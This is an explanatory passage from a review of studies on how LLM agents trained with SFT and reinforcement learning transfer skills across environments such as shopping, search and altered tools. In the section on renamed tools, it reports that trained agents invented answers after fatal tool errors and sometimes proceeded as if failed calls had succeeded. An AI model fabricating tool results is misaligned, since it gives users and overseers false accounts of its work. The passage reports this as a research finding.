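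Within an environment, skills carried over well from easy to hard tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard shopping tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5% after it trained only on easy ones. In environments not used for training, the average gain was 3.4 points, and 15 of 20 scores rose. The table compares the gain from training in each environment with the largest gain from training in a different one.

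| Tested on | Before training | After the most helpful other training | After training on the same environment | Share of the gain from other training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 28.6% | 47.1% (search) | 86.5% | 32% |
| Search | 31.2% | 33.3% (shopping) | 46.1% | 14% |
| Crafting | 33.6% | 40.8% (shopping) | 80.9% | 15% |
| Household | 26.6% | 31.5% (crafting) | 92.0% | 8% |
| Grid world | 67.0% | 80.3% (search) | 88.8% | 61% |

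These shares overstate how well training transfers, because they are based on the best of four environments, chosen after the results were known. The average gain from training in a different environment was only about 8% of the average gain from training in the environment itself.

Training on search improved shopping because the model learned to write shorter queries and became better at picking out the important details from the results. Before training, it pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got many irrelevant products. Transfer from shopping to search was much weaker. Xi and colleagues found that a model trained on household tasks repeated nearly the same search when the first one failed, whereas a model trained on search made its queries more specific.

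The 7-billion-parameter model's worst result came from grid-world training, which reduced its shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues think the model learned to rely on the list of available actions, which the grid world provides and the shop doesn't. But the same training raised the smaller model's shopping score from 15.3% to 28.4%, so reliance on the list can't fully explain the larger model's drop unless only the larger model developed it.

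Household training also had opposite effects on shopping in the two studies. It raised the larger Qwen model's score from 28.6% to 34.3% but more than halved the first Llama model's. The Qwen models could already shop to some extent, while the Llama model couldn't shop at all without extra training. Xi and colleagues also used a shopping environment that gives partial credit, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable. Neither study can separate the effect of starting ability from that of model family.

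### Several environments in sequence or together

Developers can train a model in a second environment after the first, or mix tasks from several. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model on all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments. On average, its score in the first environment fell by only 2.0 points during training in the second. For example, its shopping score fell from 86.5% to 86.3% when it trained on crafting after shopping.

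The model matched or beat a model trained only in the second environment in just five of the 20 cases, and on average it scored 2.3 points lower there. The largest shortfall was in the grid world after household training, where it scored 75.6% instead of 88.8%. These results are less favourable than the researchers' summary, which says the model generally did at least as well in the second environment as it would have without the earlier training.

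The order of training can also affect how well the model does in environments it hasn't trained in. The model scored 40.6% on crafting when it trained in the grid world and then on search, but 25.0% when the order was reversed. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with the grid world works better because the training then goes from easy to hard.

Training on a random mixture of all five environments gave good results in each, and training in all five one after another did about as well. Both are useful ways to limit forgetting. But the experiment had no sixth environment to test, so it couldn't show whether training on a mixture helps with work the model has never practised.

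*Rufus-Air* offers some evidence that a much larger model can also be trained in stages without serious forgetting. Developers at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, starting with SFT and moving through mathematics, coding and instruction following to several kinds of agent work. The model scored 77.8% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, after the instruction stage and 76.9% four stages later. Its performance on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, kept rising after the general-agent stage. The first stage had already covered many of these skills with nine million examples, and those examples may have protected the skills as the second Llama model's examples did.

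### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar tools

A model can fail in a new environment because it doesn't know the domain or because the tools work differently. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the domain nearly constant and changed the tools. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, one with SFT and one with RL, to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools for finding phone numbers, coordinates, districts, distances and ticket prices.

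They then renamed some tools, either by rewording the name, such as from `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, or by replacing it with a random code. In a harder test, they kept a tool's old name but changed its description to state that it no longer gave ticket prices and that a different tool did. In other tests, they made a tool return an error, return an instruction to use another tool, or require information in the reverse order.

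The SFT copy often chose tools by name and ignored their descriptions. When a tool returned a message saying to use a different one, it sometimes carried on as if the call had succeeded and made up the result. The RL copy adapted better to changed descriptions and explicit instructions, but it also did badly when the order of the steps was reversed. Both copies rarely admitted that a task was impossible. After a fatal error, the SFT copy tended to ignore the error message, while the RL copy usually acknowledged the problem but still invented an answer. RL training had rewarded correct answers and correct formatting, but never a refusal.

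Lv and colleagues also added altered examples to the SFT data. The first three columns of results show how many points of accuracy each model lost compared with ordinary tasks.

| Altered examples added to SFT | Misleading tool name | Instruction to use another tool | Reversed order of steps | Impossible tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback | 30.1 | 3.2 | 27.0 | 1.7% |
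| Impossible tasks | 38.9 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded names and descriptions | 14.9 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6% |

Each kind of example helped most with the problem it resembled. Practice with reworded tools also made the model much better at handling a reversed order, but practice with recoverable errors hardly taught it to refuse when recovery was impossible. A developer who hadn't thought of impossible tasks probably wouldn't have fixed that weakness by training on the other problems.

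The original model's accuracy fell only 8.5 points when one tool directed it to another, compared with 45.3 points after ordinary SFT. It presumably started with lower accuracy, but it also refused 12.2% of impossible tasks, compared with 0.2% after SFT. Lv and colleagues had used the same 12 tool names in every ordinary training example, which did little to encourage the model to use the tools' descriptions. Training with more varied tools would encourage this more.

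### Practice on many kinds of tool task

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used much more varied training. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data. They started with 363 tasks in 27 categories of professional work, including spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsing and terminal use. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 tool calls. The model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them for each token.

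The model rarely completed these tasks at first, so the researchers began with SFT on 3,000 successful or nearly successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. They then used RL on the same tasks.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the same kind | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
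| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (work in a terminal) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

Toolathlon is the closest to the training environment, since the researchers modelled the training tasks on it and reused some of its tool software. SWE-Bench Pro is a more demanding test of transfer, because none of the training tasks involved software engineering. After training, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 37.5%, and its changes added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Checking one's work and making smaller changes are useful in many domains, so the researchers may well be right that the model learned better working habits.

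We don't know whether those habits came from the tasks. The researchers didn't test SFT and RL separately, and the model may have copied the habits from Kimi K2.6. If so, imitating Kimi on completely different tasks might have helped just as much.

The reward could also have made the model try harder without making it more skilled. An agent that made six tool calls, used several different tools and finished normally would get a reward of 0.40 out of 1 even if it met none of the task's requirements. Mehta and colleagues included this minimum because the model completed so few tasks, and they acknowledge that it may explain some of the gain. They also ran the full training only once. Repeating the RL on the same tasks a second and third time made the model worse, which suggests it had begun to learn those particular tasks instead of a general skill.

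*Rufus-Air* avoids some of these problems because it reports the results of its general-agent RL stage separately. Training on the roughly 2,000 artificial tool-use tasks left after filtering raised the model's score by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas and 9.8 on Tau2-Retail. The model earned a reward only when it completed a task.

However, the model had already been trained on related tasks. General-agent examples made up about 40% of its earlier SFT data, and the name of one dataset, AReaL-tau2-data, suggests it was built for this family of customer-service tests. The developers looked for copied test questions and found none from Tau2-Bench, but practice in the same format could still have helped. RL may therefore have made the model more reliable at a kind of task it had already been trained on.

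Scores in mathematics, science, coding and following instructions also rose by 0.5 to 3.0 points after the general-agent stage, but these gains are weak evidence of transfer. The largest was on the science test GPQA, where the score rose from 73.4% to 76.4%. The same starting model had scored 71.1% in the developers' previous evaluation, so differences between evaluations could account for most of the gain.

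### General tool use and domain skill

The most encouraging results come from training on many kinds of task, but those studies also used larger models, and their tests had more in common with the training.

| Study | Model | RL training | Changes elsewhere, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paying Less Generalization Tax* | Llama 3.1 8B | One environment at a time | −19.4 to +1.5 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | One environment at a time | −18.3 to +18.5 |
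| Mehta and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 363 tasks in 27 categories, after SFT on the same tasks | +2.8 to +9.6 |
| *Rufus-Air* | GLM-4.5-Air, 106B | About 2,000 artificial tool tasks | +7.8 and +9.8 |

Varied training probably helps. An agent can succeed by memorising the tool names, the layout of the observations and the list of actions if these never change, but it has to learn to read descriptions and check results if they differ from task to task. In the experiments with irrelevant text and reworded tools, adding variety improved small models even though the underlying tasks stayed the same, which supports this explanation.

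Some of every agent's skills apply across domains, such as writing a valid tool call, searching with a short query, noticing an error and checking the final result. Others are specific to one domain, such as knowing which insurance claims need a second signature. Training on office tasks can help an agent read the claim and fill in the form correctly, but it won't teach the agent a rule that those tasks don't include. The agent could look the rule up, but only if it realised that one might exist.

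These parts can have very different effects on a score. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 insurance tasks, 25 because it mishandles the tools and 35 because it doesn't know the rules. Practice with tools in other domains could raise its success rate from 40% to at most 65%. An agent that already handles tools well couldn't gain even those 25 points.

None of the five studies divides its gains this way. Developers could estimate the two parts by giving one copy of the agent the missing domain rules and another a harness that corrects invalid tool calls. If the rules fix most of the failures, more practice with tools elsewhere is unlikely to close the gap. The comparison would be imperfect because a long list of rules might also confuse the agent.

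### How far the results apply to leading agents

The single-environment results, like those for mathematics training, come from small models, some of which could hardly do the tasks before training. Leading developers can also include examples that preserve older skills and test for forgetting during training, so their agents may lose much less.

The two larger models are more relevant, but neither was among the strongest available. A leading agent probably already checks its work and handles errors better than the Qwen model did before training, so it may have less to gain from another set of office tasks. But it might learn more from each new task because it starts out knowing more. The five studies can't show which effect is larger.

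Companies rarely publish their training data, so a commercial agent may score well on a new insurance benchmark because it trained on similar claims. A developer could test transfer more directly by training two copies of an agent on the same large mixture of tasks and adding insurance tasks for only one. The difference between their scores on new insurance tasks would show how much the agent still needs training in insurance.
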